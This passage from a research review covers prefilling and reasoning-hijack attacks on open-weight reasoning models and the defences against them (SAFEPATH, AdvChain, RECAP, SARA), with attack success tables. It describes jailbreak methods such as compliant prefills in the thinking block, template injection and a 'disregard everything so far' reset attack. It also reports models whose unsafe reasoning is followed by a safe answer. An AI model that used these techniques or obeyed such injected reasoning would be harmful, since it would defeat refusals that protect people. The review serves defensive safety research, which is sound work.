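They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer. The gap between the two scores was 3.43 times as large with an empty block as after full reasoning, and they concluded that an empty block pushes the model towards refusal. The ratio supports that conclusion only if "Sorry" scored higher in both cases. If "Okay" scored higher in both, the same ratio would mean that refusal had become less likely. The three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret.

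Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a safety "instinct" which reasoning can undermine. The results for brief thinking fit this. On WildJailbreak, the 7B model gained 40 points from early closure but lost about 25 of them when the block contained one bland sentence. That sentence asserts that the model can answer, so it is a very mild compliant prefill rather than a neutral one. It affected the larger models much less.

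Extended thinking also helped, most of all on StrongReject, perhaps because a longer trace gave the model more chances to reconsider. So longer reasoning doesn't always reduce safety. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, likewise found that longer outputs made R1 safer against some attacks and less safe against others.

Early closure makes a reasoning model safer but weakens the reasoning people use it for. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five of the distilled models and confirmed the gain in safety. The 32B model's rate of harmful output on StrongReject fell from 19.8% to zero. However, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 63.3% to 30.0%, and the 14B model's fell from 70.0% to 13.3%.

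### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Many comparisons of reasoning and ordinary models use R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found R1 significantly less safe than V3 in some categories, such as chemical and biological weapons. Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer on AIR-Bench but much less safe with a code interpreter. The two models had different training, so neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

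Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. In August 2025, Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3 with jailbreak attacks in the user's message. The table shows the ASR in percent on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, with thinking off and then on. A response counted as harmful only if all three judge models agreed that it was.

| Model | Adversarial string | Examples of compliance in the prompt | Control tokens in the user's message |
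|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 79.5 / 88.0 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 81.0 / 86.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26.0 / 47.5 | 62.5 / 55.5 | 39.5 / 46.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.5 / 25.5 | 2.5 / 11.0 | 18.0 / 18.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0 / 26.0 | 2.0 / 7.5 | 11.5 / 17.5 |

The ASR was higher with thinking on in ten of the twelve comparisons. On AdvBench it was higher in eleven of twelve, and the adversarial string's ASR on the 8B model rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. The attack in the last column, a form of template injection, had little effect on the larger models on AdvBench, never exceeding 2.1% on the 4B and 8B versions. Yang also reports a fourth attack, AutoDAN, but its thinking-off and thinking-on figures are practically identical across the two sets of requests, so they can't safely count as separate evidence. The study's comparison for the distilled R1 models is weaker still, because the "non-thinking" results come from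 different models.

Yang found that harmful responses tended to have longer reasoning, and that about a third of them mentioned educational purposes. About 80% of the harmful responses contained phrases from a refusal list, which Yang takes as a sign that the models recognised the harm and went ahead anyway. The list includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not", so the share of responses that show such recognition is probably lower.

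The pattern does not hold for every hybrid model. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 was slightly safer with thinking on. Its score for harmful output on plain requests was 26.7% with thinking and 28.3% without, a difference of about two prompts in 120. Under jailbreaks, the scores were 25.0% with thinking and 34.4% without.

### Defenders write the opening instead

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (March 2025) tested whether a few words added to a model's reasoning could also steer it towards caution, not just compliance. The method requires no training. Software inserts a sentence when a trigger appears in the reasoning, such as the marker that opens the thinking block or a word like "wait". In the main safety experiment, the sentence came at the start of the reasoning and described the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant.

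On XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, three distilled R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests on their own. Adding the sentence raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. The 14B and 32B models still answered almost all the harmless requests, with compliance falling by less than two points, but the 7B model's compliance fell further. With both the sentence and a prompt that put safety first, the 32B model refused about 75% of the harmful requests and answered 95% of the harmless ones. On SORRY-Bench, adding the sentence on top of a standard safety prompt raised refusals by nearly 20 points, to about 87%.

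Inserting the sentence in the middle or near the end of the reasoning worked less well. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* suggests that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. Its attention maps, which show which earlier tokens the model uses at each step, also indicate that the model draws mostly on its own reasoning and much less on the user's message. That would explain why a sentence in the thinking block has more effect than the same reminder in the prompt. It would also apply to an attacker's sentence, though these tests inserted only the defender's. Yang's defence, which delivers a similar sentence through the user's message, cut the adversarial-string ASR on Qwen3 8B from 26.0% to 0.6%. On the 0.6B model, AutoDAN's ASR on AdvBench stayed at 97%.

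In May, Jeung and colleagues published SAFEPATH, which fine-tuned two distilled R1 models to begin their reasoning on harmful requests with the words "Let's think about safety first". They trained the models only on those eight tokens and left the thinking block open, so the models could then reason freely. For the 8B model, they mixed in mathematics problems to preserve its abilities. Training took 4.1 minutes for the 7B model and 1.5 minutes for the 8B model.

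The tests included a reasoning prefill with a single fixed [compliant opening]. The table shows rates of harmful output in percent, except for the last row, which shows accuracy.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, no attack | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| Role-play jailbreak (DAN) | 79.0 | 8.3 | 82.7 | 5.7 |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
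| Reasoning prefill | 26.2 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 46.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

SAFEPATH helped least against the prefill, probably because the attacker's words occupy the place where the model has learned to write the trained phrase. On the 7B model, it removed about nine-tenths of the successful role-play attacks but only three-tenths of the successful prefills. The phrase can still appear later in the reasoning. It appeared more than eight times per response under PAIR, but Jeung and colleagues give no such count for prefilling. Training the models to refuse outright raised the ASR under the prefill from 26.2% to 32.2% on the 7B model and from 18.1% to 25.7% on the 8B model.

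The prefill results are hard to compare with the other rows. Both untrained models produced harmful output less often under the prefill than on plain StrongReject requests, so the tests probably used different requests or scoring. Testing one fixed opening also gives little evidence of how well a tailored prefill would work.

Jeung and colleagues also supplied the safety phrase as a reasoning prefill, with no training. This reduced the 32B model's harmful output on StrongReject from 19.8% to 7.3%, while its AIME accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 60.0%. When they trained the 8B model, the wording strongly affected accuracy. A model trained to open with a statement that the request was harmful also did so on harmless problems, and its accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 90.4% to 47.6%, compared with 84.0% for the softer safety phrase.

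### What early closure measures

Let x be a harmful request and r the reasoning the model writes. The chance of a refusal under normal use is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(refusal | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(refusal | x, r)

Early closure replaces this average with a single term, P(refusal | x, empty block), which shows whether the model can refuse without reasoning. The distilled R1 models clearly can, so their poor scores in normal use come from what they write in the thinking block. If a model becomes less safe with an empty block, its refusals depend on its reasoning. Surveys in early 2026 found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so early closure can make some open-weight models safer and others less safe.

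A model that scores well under early closure can still be vulnerable to other attacks by its user. An attacker can follow the empty block with an answer prefill, which Jiang and colleagues did not test, or leave the block open and write the start of r. In the second case, safety depends on P(refusal | x, r) for hostile reasoning that the model would rarely write itself. SAFEPATH's small gain under a prefill suggests that training a model to begin its reasoning well does little to raise this probability. In autumn 2025, *RECAP* targeted it directly by rewarding models for overriding flawed reasoning.

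## September and October 2025: training models to override flawed reasoning

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers began training models to override flawed reasoning. The AdvChain method has the model imitate examples of bad reasoning followed by a correction. RECAP starts the model on bad reasoning and rewards it for ending with a good answer.

### Reasoning borrowed from another model

Before designing RECAP, Peng, Smith and colleagues measured how far a model follows reasoning that another model began (*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, 2025). They used five distilled R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, they took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model, the 1.5B, and placed them at the start of another model's thinking block. That model then finished the reasoning and answered.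 They repeated the test with reasoning from the safest distilled model, the 32B. GPT-4o judged only the final answer.

The table gives the safety scores in percent. The rounded figures follow from the averages and percentage changes that Peng and colleagues report.

| Model that continues | No prefill | 200 words from the 1.5B model | 200 words from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
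| 7B | about 36 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| 8B | about 58 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 95 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Each model's safety score moved towards that of the model that had written the opening. Qwen3-4B became less safe even with the 32B model's reasoning, because its own was safer. The 1.5B and 32B models barely changed when they continued their own first 200 words, so the content of the prefill mattered, not the act of inserting it. The 32B model lost 37 points, more than any other, so size gave no protection.

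Peng and colleagues summarise these results as a 36.4% fall with the unsafe reasoning and a 91.7% rise with the safer reasoning. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points. The average for the four distilled models that continued the 1.5B model's reasoning fell from 58.43% to 37.14%, a drop of 21.3 points, or 36.4% of the starting average. Averaging the four models' separate relative changes also gives 36.4%.

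The size of the rise depends heavily on the averaging method. The 91.7% figure is the mean of four relative increases: roughly 265% for the 1.5B model, 77% for the 7B, 23% for the 8B and 2% for the 14B. The 1.5B model raises that mean the most because its score started at only 14.01%. The average score rose from 43.88% to 63.82%, an increase of 19.9 points, or 45%.

The effect also appeared on harmless tasks. The 32B model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning. On harmless requests from XSTest, it gave helpful answers 97.2% of the time on its own and 88.0% after an opening from the more cautious Qwen3-4B.

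Peng and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, which gives a model little practice at correcting reasoning that someone else has started badly. Qi and colleagues had already found that chat models lacked similar practice with their answers, and had addressed this by training them on examples of recovery from a bad start.

### Supervised examples of drift and correction

*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of recovery examples to the thinking block. Zhu, Wu and colleagues argue that small missteps grow as the reasoning continues, which they call the snowball effect. To show this, they collected responses to harmful requests in which the reasoning began safely but the answer was harmful. GPT-4o rated each reasoning step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The average rating began below 1.5 and often exceeded 4 by the end. For harmless requests that ended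 in a refusal, helpfulness ratings began above 4.5 and often fell below 2.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues selected responses that started well and ended badly, so some deterioration was certain. Averaging also obscures whether individual responses declined gradually or abruptly, since abrupt turns at different points in different responses would produce a similarly smooth curve.

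Their remedy doesn't depend on the deterioration being gradual. Earlier fine-tuning sets showed models only flawless reasoning. Zhu and colleagues took 1,000 examples from such a set, known as STAR-1, and its harmless counterpart, and had a stronger "teacher" model damage and then repair the reasoning:

- In 800 examples, the request is harmful. The teacher inserts a passage that starts to justify helping, then a passage that recognises the danger and returns to the refusal.
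- In 200 examples, the request is harmless. The teacher inserts a passage of needless caution, then a passage that dismisses it as a false alarm and returns to helping.

If c₁ to cₙ are the steps of the original reasoning and a is the answer, training maximises

log P(c₁, …, cₖ, drift, correction, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ, a | x)

AdvChain trains the model to predict every token, including the tempting passage, whereas Qi and colleagues' examples used the harmful text only as context. AdvChain may therefore teach a model to write the tempting passage as well as the correction. Its safety tests would miss this because Llama Guard judged only the final answer.

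Zhu and colleagues tested resistance to a reasoning prefill using 150 requests that the 7B distilled R1 had refused. The teacher rewrote that model's safe reasoning so that it turned towards compliance partway through, and the model under test had to continue from there. The table compares the ASR in this test with the over-refusal rate on XSTest, both in percent. STAR-1, SafeChain and UnsafeChain are supervised training sets of the same size as AdvChain's.

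| Training | R1 7B, hijacked reasoning | R1 7B, over-refusal | Qwen3 4B, hijacked reasoning | Qwen3 4B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.67 | 16.8 | 30.00 | 10.8 |
| STAR-1 | 54.67 | 42.0 | 12.67 | 26.8 |
| SafeChain | 44.00 | 28.8 | 14.00 | 15.4 |
| UnsafeChain | 60.67 | 24.8 | 39.33 | 16.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 14.67 | 66.4 | not tested | not tested |
| AdvChain | 9.33 | 18.0 | 8.67 | 12.5 |

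AdvChain had the lowest ASR on both models and added less than two points of over-refusal. RealSafe-R1 had the next-lowest ASR on the 7B model but added much more over-refusal. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 15,000 examples of R1 reasoning its way to a refusal. In their own tests, the 7B version refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless requests outright, up from 8.4% before training. The same data had less effect on the 32B version, which refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%.

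AdvChain also lowered ASR when attackers left the reasoning alone. On HarmBench, which uses plain harmful requests, the 7B model's ASR fell from 51.0% to 4.5% and Qwen3 4B's fell from 24.0% to 4.0%, though STAR-1 training did slightly better on Qwen3 4B, at 2.5%. The corrected reasoning mattered most when something had misdirected the model. On a set of jailbreak prompts, AdvChain cut Qwen3 4B's ASR from 79.1% to 17.4%, compared with 37.2% after STAR-1 training.

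The training slightly reduced other abilities, with accuracy on AIME 2024 falling by about two points on both models. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mix of the 1,000 examples, a larger share of reasoning that drifted towards harm lowered the ASR, and a larger share of needlessly cautious reasoning lowered over-refusal. They acknowledge that the teacher limits how varied the examples can be, and that the method covers single exchanges, not attacks spread over a conversation.

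### Rewarding recovery instead of demonstrating it

RECAP, short for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling, leaves the correction to the model. A counter-aligned prefill is an opening that reasons towards the wrong outcome: towards helping with a harmful request, or towards refusing a harmless one. Peng and colleagues train with them as follows:

1. They collect 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse and 3,000 mathematics problems.
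2. For each harmful request, the 7B distilled R1 writes five reasoning traces, and Llama Guard selects one that it classes as unsafe. If it finds none, it takes the one it considers least likely to be safe. For the harmless requests, a copy of the 7B model fine-tuned to be overcautious writes the reasoning. The first 500 words become the prefill.
3. Half of the harmful and harmless requests get a prefill. The other half, and all the mathematics problems, start normally.
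4. The model in training writes 16 continuations for each prompt. Each contains the rest of the reasoning and a final answer.
5. Reward models score the final answer only. A safety classifier from IBM gives harmful requests a continuous score, and another model gives harmless ones 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness. Mathematics answers earn a reward if they are correct.
6. An update makes continuations that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

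If the model simply continues the prefill, it gets a low reward. It has to change direction to do well, but it can do so in its own words.

The update comes from DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning method. Let Rᵢ be the reward for continuation i. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose four continuations of a prefilled harmful request earn hypothetical rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the one safe continuation has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, which means a single successful recovery is enough to push training toward safe continuations.

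For each token oᵢₜ, let ρᵢₜ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the prefill has ℓ tokens, training maximises

J = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ₍ₜ﹥ℓ₎ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ ) ]

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote itself across the group and E is an average over prompts. The clip function limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. The inner sum starts after the prefill, so the model gets neither credit nor blame for words it did not write. This separates RECAP from AdvChain, which trains on the drift itself. DAPO also discards prompts on which every continuation fails or every one does well, because these give no useful comparison.

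Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It puts a lower bound on RECAP's advantage in expected reward over ordinary DAPO after T training steps:

Δ ≥ β Σₜ (γₜ − εₜ − ζₜ) − a small error

Here β is the weight of prefilled cases in the evaluation, γₜ is RECAP's gain on such cases at step t, εₜ is the approximation error and ζₜ is the accidental gain on them from ordinary training. The bound guarantees an advantage only if γₜ is large enough, which the theorem cannot establish. Ordinary training produced more than half of the total improvement under prefilling in Peng and colleagues' own results. This suggests that ζₜ is not close to zero, although they expect it to be because ordinary training never includes prefilled cases.

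### Results on the 8B and 14B models

The table shows results for two distilled R1 models before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO without prefills), and after RECAP. All values are percentages. The first four rows are safety scores, the next two are the share of harmless requests that received a helpful answer, and the last two are accuracy. The test prefills came from the 1.5B model.

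| Test | 8B, original | 8B, ordinary | 8B, RECAP | 14B, original | 14B, ordinary | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, no prefill | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongReject, reasoning prefill | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| Jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Expert-written jailbreaks (Fortress) | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
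| Harmless requests, XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Harmless requests, Fortress | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| MATH500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

Ordinary training made both models almost perfectly safe on StrongReject without a prefill. With a prefill, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to about 65 of the 313 requests after ordinary training, compared with about four after RECAP. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, which teaches the model to imitate good reasoning, helped less than either method, raising the 8B model's score to 77.00% without a prefill and only 59.42% with one.

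RECAP also did better on jailbreaks in the user's message, even though these do not resemble the prefills used in its training. It beat ordinary training by 12 to 18 points in each comparison. On Fortress, however, the 14B model reached 79.05% with STAR-1, almost the same as with RECAP.

The reduction in over-refusal is less certain. Ordinary training cut the 8B model's XSTest score from 90.40% to 78.00%, and RECAP avoided that loss. But in a separate run without mathematics problems, ordinary training left the score at 90.40%, so the large gap may be partly due to the mix of training prompts. There was no difference on the 14B model.

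RECAP does not damage mathematical ability, but the gains are small. Across three training runs, the 8B model averaged 72.2% on AIME 2024 after RECAP and 64.5% after ordinary training, while the 14B model averaged 85.6% after both. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

A revised version of the paper from August 2026 checks whether the automatic judge favoured RECAP. Three people rescored 250 responses and rated 92.8% of those from RECAP as safe, compared with 82.0% of those from ordinary training. GPT-4o's figures were within a percentage point of theirs. The revision also reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained on prefills from a small Llama model scored 99.68% in the prefilled test, the same as with prefills from the 7B distilled R1, so RECAP doesn't need bad reasoning from a related model.

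### How much bad reasoning, and of what kind

Peng and colleagues varied the prefills while training the 8B model only on the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests. In these runs, only harmful requests had prefills. The table gives, in percent, safety scores for StrongReject with a prefill and for WildJailbreak, and the share of helpful answers on XSTest.

| Change to the training prefills | StrongReject, prefilled | WildJailbreak | XSTest, helpful |
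|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests: none | 87.54 | 69.15 | 90.40 |
| Share: 25% | 95.21 | 67.15 | 96.00 |
| Share: 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 92.00 |
| Share: 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 91.16 |
| Share: 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 89.80 |
| Length: 100 words | 92.97 | 73.85 | 92.40 |
| Length: 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 92.00 |
| Length: 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 91.20 |
| Length: 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.80 |
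| Source: unsafe reasoning | 96.81 | 89.50 | 91.55 |
| Source: no prefill | 82.42 | 63.40 | 92.00 |
| Source: safe reasoning | 57.83 | 33.85 | 96.60 |

Adding prefills to 25% of the harmful requests gave most of the benefit against prefills, but resistance to jailbreaks required a larger share. When every harmful request had a prefill, the WildJailbreak score dropped again. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model then never learned to start safe reasoning by itself. They chose 50% as a compromise between safety and helpfulness. Longer prefills helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words helpfulness and most safety scores declined.

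The source of the reasoning made by far the largest difference. The model trained on *safe* prefills did much worse than the one trained without prefills, even on plain StrongReject requests, where it scored 71.88% against 97.44%. A model given a safe opening can earn its reward by continuing it, so it doesn't learn to start safely or to correct unsafe reasoning. DAPO probably also discarded many of these prompts because every continuation scored well.

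The training runs without prefills scored 79.23%, 87.54% and 82.42% on the same prefilled test, depending on the training prompts. Gaps of a few points between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, but the effect of the source is too large for this variation to explain.

### Replaced reasoning and repeated resets

A user who knows about RECAP can try to leave the model no chance to correct flawed reasoning. Peng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on StrongReject.

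In the first test, flawed reasoning fills the whole thinking block, the block closes, and the model has to answer immediately. The 8B model had a safety score of 98.08% after RECAP and 70.29% after ordinary training, a gap of 27.8 percentage points. The 14B model scored 96.49% and 73.48%, a gap of 23.0 points. Peng and colleagues report an average advantage of 35.4%, which is again a mean of relative changes.

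This result complicates their explanation of why RECAP works. They attribute its robustness to self-reflection, in which the model questions its own reasoning. On WildJailbreak, RECAP models did this in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. But with the thinking block closed, the model cannot reflect before it answers, and it still refuses almost every request. Training must also have taught it to discount bad reasoning when it writes the answer.

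In the other test, the attacker gives the model a chance to recover and answer, then adds a sentence telling it to disregard everything so far, inserts the same flawed reasoning again and has it continue. After one, two and three rounds, the safety score was 79.23%, 70.29% and 69.65% with ordinary training, and 98.72%, 98.08% and 97.44% with RECAP. Between the first and third rounds, unsafe answers with RECAP rose only from about four to about eight in 313.

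Both tests vary where the flawed reasoning goes and how often it appears. Neither test searches for reasoning that works especially well against the trained model or adds an answer prefill after the closed block. Peng and colleagues' attacks through the user's message were harder to resist. They used requests disguised as code, requests rewritten into innocent scenarios and automatically optimised strings. Between 12% and 21% of these attempts on the 8B model still succeeded after RECAP, compared with between 29% and 48% after ordinary training.

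### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so its effect on the thinking block is uncertain. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) independently repeated RECAP training and scored the thinking block and final answer separately. They used the 14B distilled R1 and a newer 8B distilled R1 built on Qwen3, with 2,000 training prompts and four continuations per prompt instead of 16. Their test prefills joined a fixed [compliant opening] to 100 tokens of reasoning from the 1.5B model.

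They counted reasoning as safety-aware if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. They also checked whether the reasoning and answer agreed, with both safe or both unsafe. For this check, reasoning counted as safe if it was safety-aware or if a guard model found nothing harmful in it. The table gives the results under prefilling, in percent. SARA is their own method.

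| Model and training | Safe answers | Safety-aware reasoning | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 87.86 | 53.40 | 66.77 |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.40 | 57.80 | 70.93 |
| 8B, SARA | 97.44 | 75.10 | 85.30 |
| 14B, original | 53.67 | 32.90 | 74.44 |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.04 | 70.90 | 80.51 |
| 14B, SARA | 95.85 | 77.00 | 84.66 |

When others tested RECAP, its answers were still safe about 99% of the time on both models. The safety of its reasoning improved much less, especially on the 8B model, where the reasoning and answer differed in safety in 29% of responses. Since fewer than 1% of the answers were unsafe, nearly all of these cases were unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports the same pattern for other standard reinforcement learning methods, which made final answers safe without aligning the reasoning.

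SARA keeps the counter-aligned prefills but changes the reward for harmful requests to

R = ½ × R_reasoning × (1 − k/N) + ½ × R_answer

where R_reasoning and R_answer are safety scores for the two parts, N is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the number that come before the first safety-aware one. If that sentence comes after five of 20 sentences, the factor is 0.75. If it never comes, the reasoning earns nothing. The change made safety-aware reasoning more common on both models, at a cost of two to three points in the safety of the answers.

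RECAP was much less effective against H-CoT, an attack that places invented reasoning in the user's message. After RECAP training, the 8B model answered safely 50% of the time and the 14B model 56%, up from 16% for both. SARA scored no higher than 52% and 56%. Training the models to override bad reasoning in the thinking block only partly protected them against similar material elsewhere in the sequence.

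The evidence for RECAP also comes from small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. There is little reason to assume larger models would be easier to protect, since Struppek and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more robust to prefills.

The weakest point is the choice of test prefills. Peng and colleagues took theirs from a 1.5B model, and Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues used the same procedure to make the prefills for training and testing. Neither group tried prefills tailored to begin the way the trained model usually does. AdvChain's hijacking test comes closest, because its prefills came from the 7B model's own reasoning. But they imitate that model as it was before training, and the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that fixed prefixes from other models cover only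 a narrow part of the errors a model makes itself.

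## January and February 2026: two surveys of open-weight models

The tests of RECAP and AdvChain covered small models and a narrow range of prefills. Two surveys in early 2026 were much broader. Researchers at Huawei tested the same text in two positions on 32 models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tried 115 prefills per request on 50 models. The results seem to conflict on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which rank among the safest in Huawei's survey but help with at least 99% of harmful requests in FAR.AI's.

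### The same text in two positions

In January, Li and colleagues at Huawei tested models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Their roughly 22,000 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench, SorryBench and StrongReject. The last two supplied about 96% of the prompts, many of which already contained one of 56 jailbreak techniques.

A small Qwen3 model rewrote each request as the opening of compliant reasoning. A stronger version of the attack added a fixed sentence before and after this opening. The researchers placed the text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the target model's output, which was the thinking block when thinking was on and the answer when it was off.

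The two inputs therefore contained the same words, but one placed the inserted text before the control tokens that open the model's turn, and the other placed it after them. Any difference in the results must come from position.

The text raised the average ASR much more at the start of the output (by 41.4 percentage points with thinking off and 34.6 with thinking on) than at the end of the user's message (by 5.0 and 2.8 points). Li and colleagues describe the 41.4-point rise as 3.4-fold, which implies an increase from about 17% to about 59%. The most extreme case was ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, whose ASR rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

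Because these figures count unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers, the table separates the two for six reasoning models on SorryBench, with thinking turned on and the stronger text used. All values are ASRs in percent.

| Model | End of user's message, whole response | Start of thinking block, reasoning | Start of thinking block, answer | Start of thinking block, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
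| Seed-OSS-36B | 10.4 | 38.8 | 20.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5 | 33.4 | 16.6 | 39.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.9 | 33.1 | 20.1 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.8 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 5.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 10.5 |

Under a reasoning prefill, the first four models wrote unsafe reasoning far more often than unsafe answers. Seed-OSS's 43.8% here is less than half of its headline figure, so that extreme result is weak evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts or in other modes.

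The scoring rule depends on a guard model, Qwen3Guard, that can misclassify a discussion of harm as harmful. In one example from Li and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B plainly refused, yet the guard labeled the response unsafe about 10% of the time and controversial another 10%. They took the majority of nine verdicts for each response. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Voting reduces this random error, but it can't correct a guard that consistently misclassifies a certain style of reasoning.

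### Which models held up

Li and colleagues ranked the models by average ASR over five datasets. For each dataset, they used the model's highest ASR across the insertions and, for hybrid models, across both thinking modes. GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. Seed-OSS, the distilled R1 models and an older Mistral model were the most vulnerable.

Training seems to have mattered more than size, which didn't explain the ranking. Larger models were more vulnerable in most families, but in Gemma 3 the larger model was safer. Newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral models generally did better than their predecessors, and models distilled from R1 generally did worse than the models they started from. When the inserted text was in the user's message, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had an ASR of 7.9% on AdvBench, compared with 58.6% for the version distilled from R1.

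On plain requests, most hybrid models were less safe with thinking on, partly because they wrote unsafe thoughts before refusing. But when the output began with the inserted text, thinking usually made them safer. The clearest example was GPT-OSS-120B, whose ASR on AdvBench under the stronger text was 0% with thinking on and 35.2% with thinking off.

A sample response suggests why. Given compliant reasoning at the start of its thinking block, GPT-OSS-20B immediately began analyzing whether policy allowed the request, concluded that it did not, and refused. Because the thinking block was still open, the model could make that check before answering.

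### Why position might matter

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between positions, and the first is more convincing. During training, the model learns to predict only the text after the control tokens that open its turn, and safety training teaches it to evaluate harmful requests that come before them. Developers rarely train a model to reject harmful text in its own turn, so it continues such text as if it were a correct beginning. This explanation extends the idea of shallow alignment to the thinking block.

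The second explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Let U be the user's request, A the inserted text and S the control tokens. The two sequences are U, A, S and U, S, A. In simplified form, the attention output is

α_U V_U + α_A V_A + α_S V_S

where V is the information that each stretch of text contributes and α is its share of the attention. Li and colleagues assume that the most recent tokens receive nearly all of the attention. The output is then close to V_S when the control tokens come last and close to V_A when the inserted text comes last. Since the inserted text is more harmful than the control tokens, the second sequence pushes the model further towards harm.

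The paper presents this as a simplified theoretical proof, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the model pays almost no attention to U. Such a model could hardly answer ordinary questions. If the argument were right, compliant text should also work at the start of any output, including GPT-OSS's thinking block, but it had no effect there on AdvBench.

The measurements are consistent with the theory but don't test it. On GPT-OSS-20B, entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, was higher throughout the response when the text was placed at the start of the output. Entropy could equally have been higher because the model gave substantial probability to both continuing and refusing.

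### 115 prefills for each request

In February, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI used 23 kinds of prefill, whereas Li and colleagues had varied the position of essentially one kind of text. An abliterated Gemma 3 model wrote five variants of each of 20 kinds, and simple programs produced the other three kinds by transforming existing prefills. None of the 23 imitated the habits of a particular model.

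The main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It required 20,585 prefills (179 × 115). The tests were repeated on the 313 requests in StrongReject. The 50 models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

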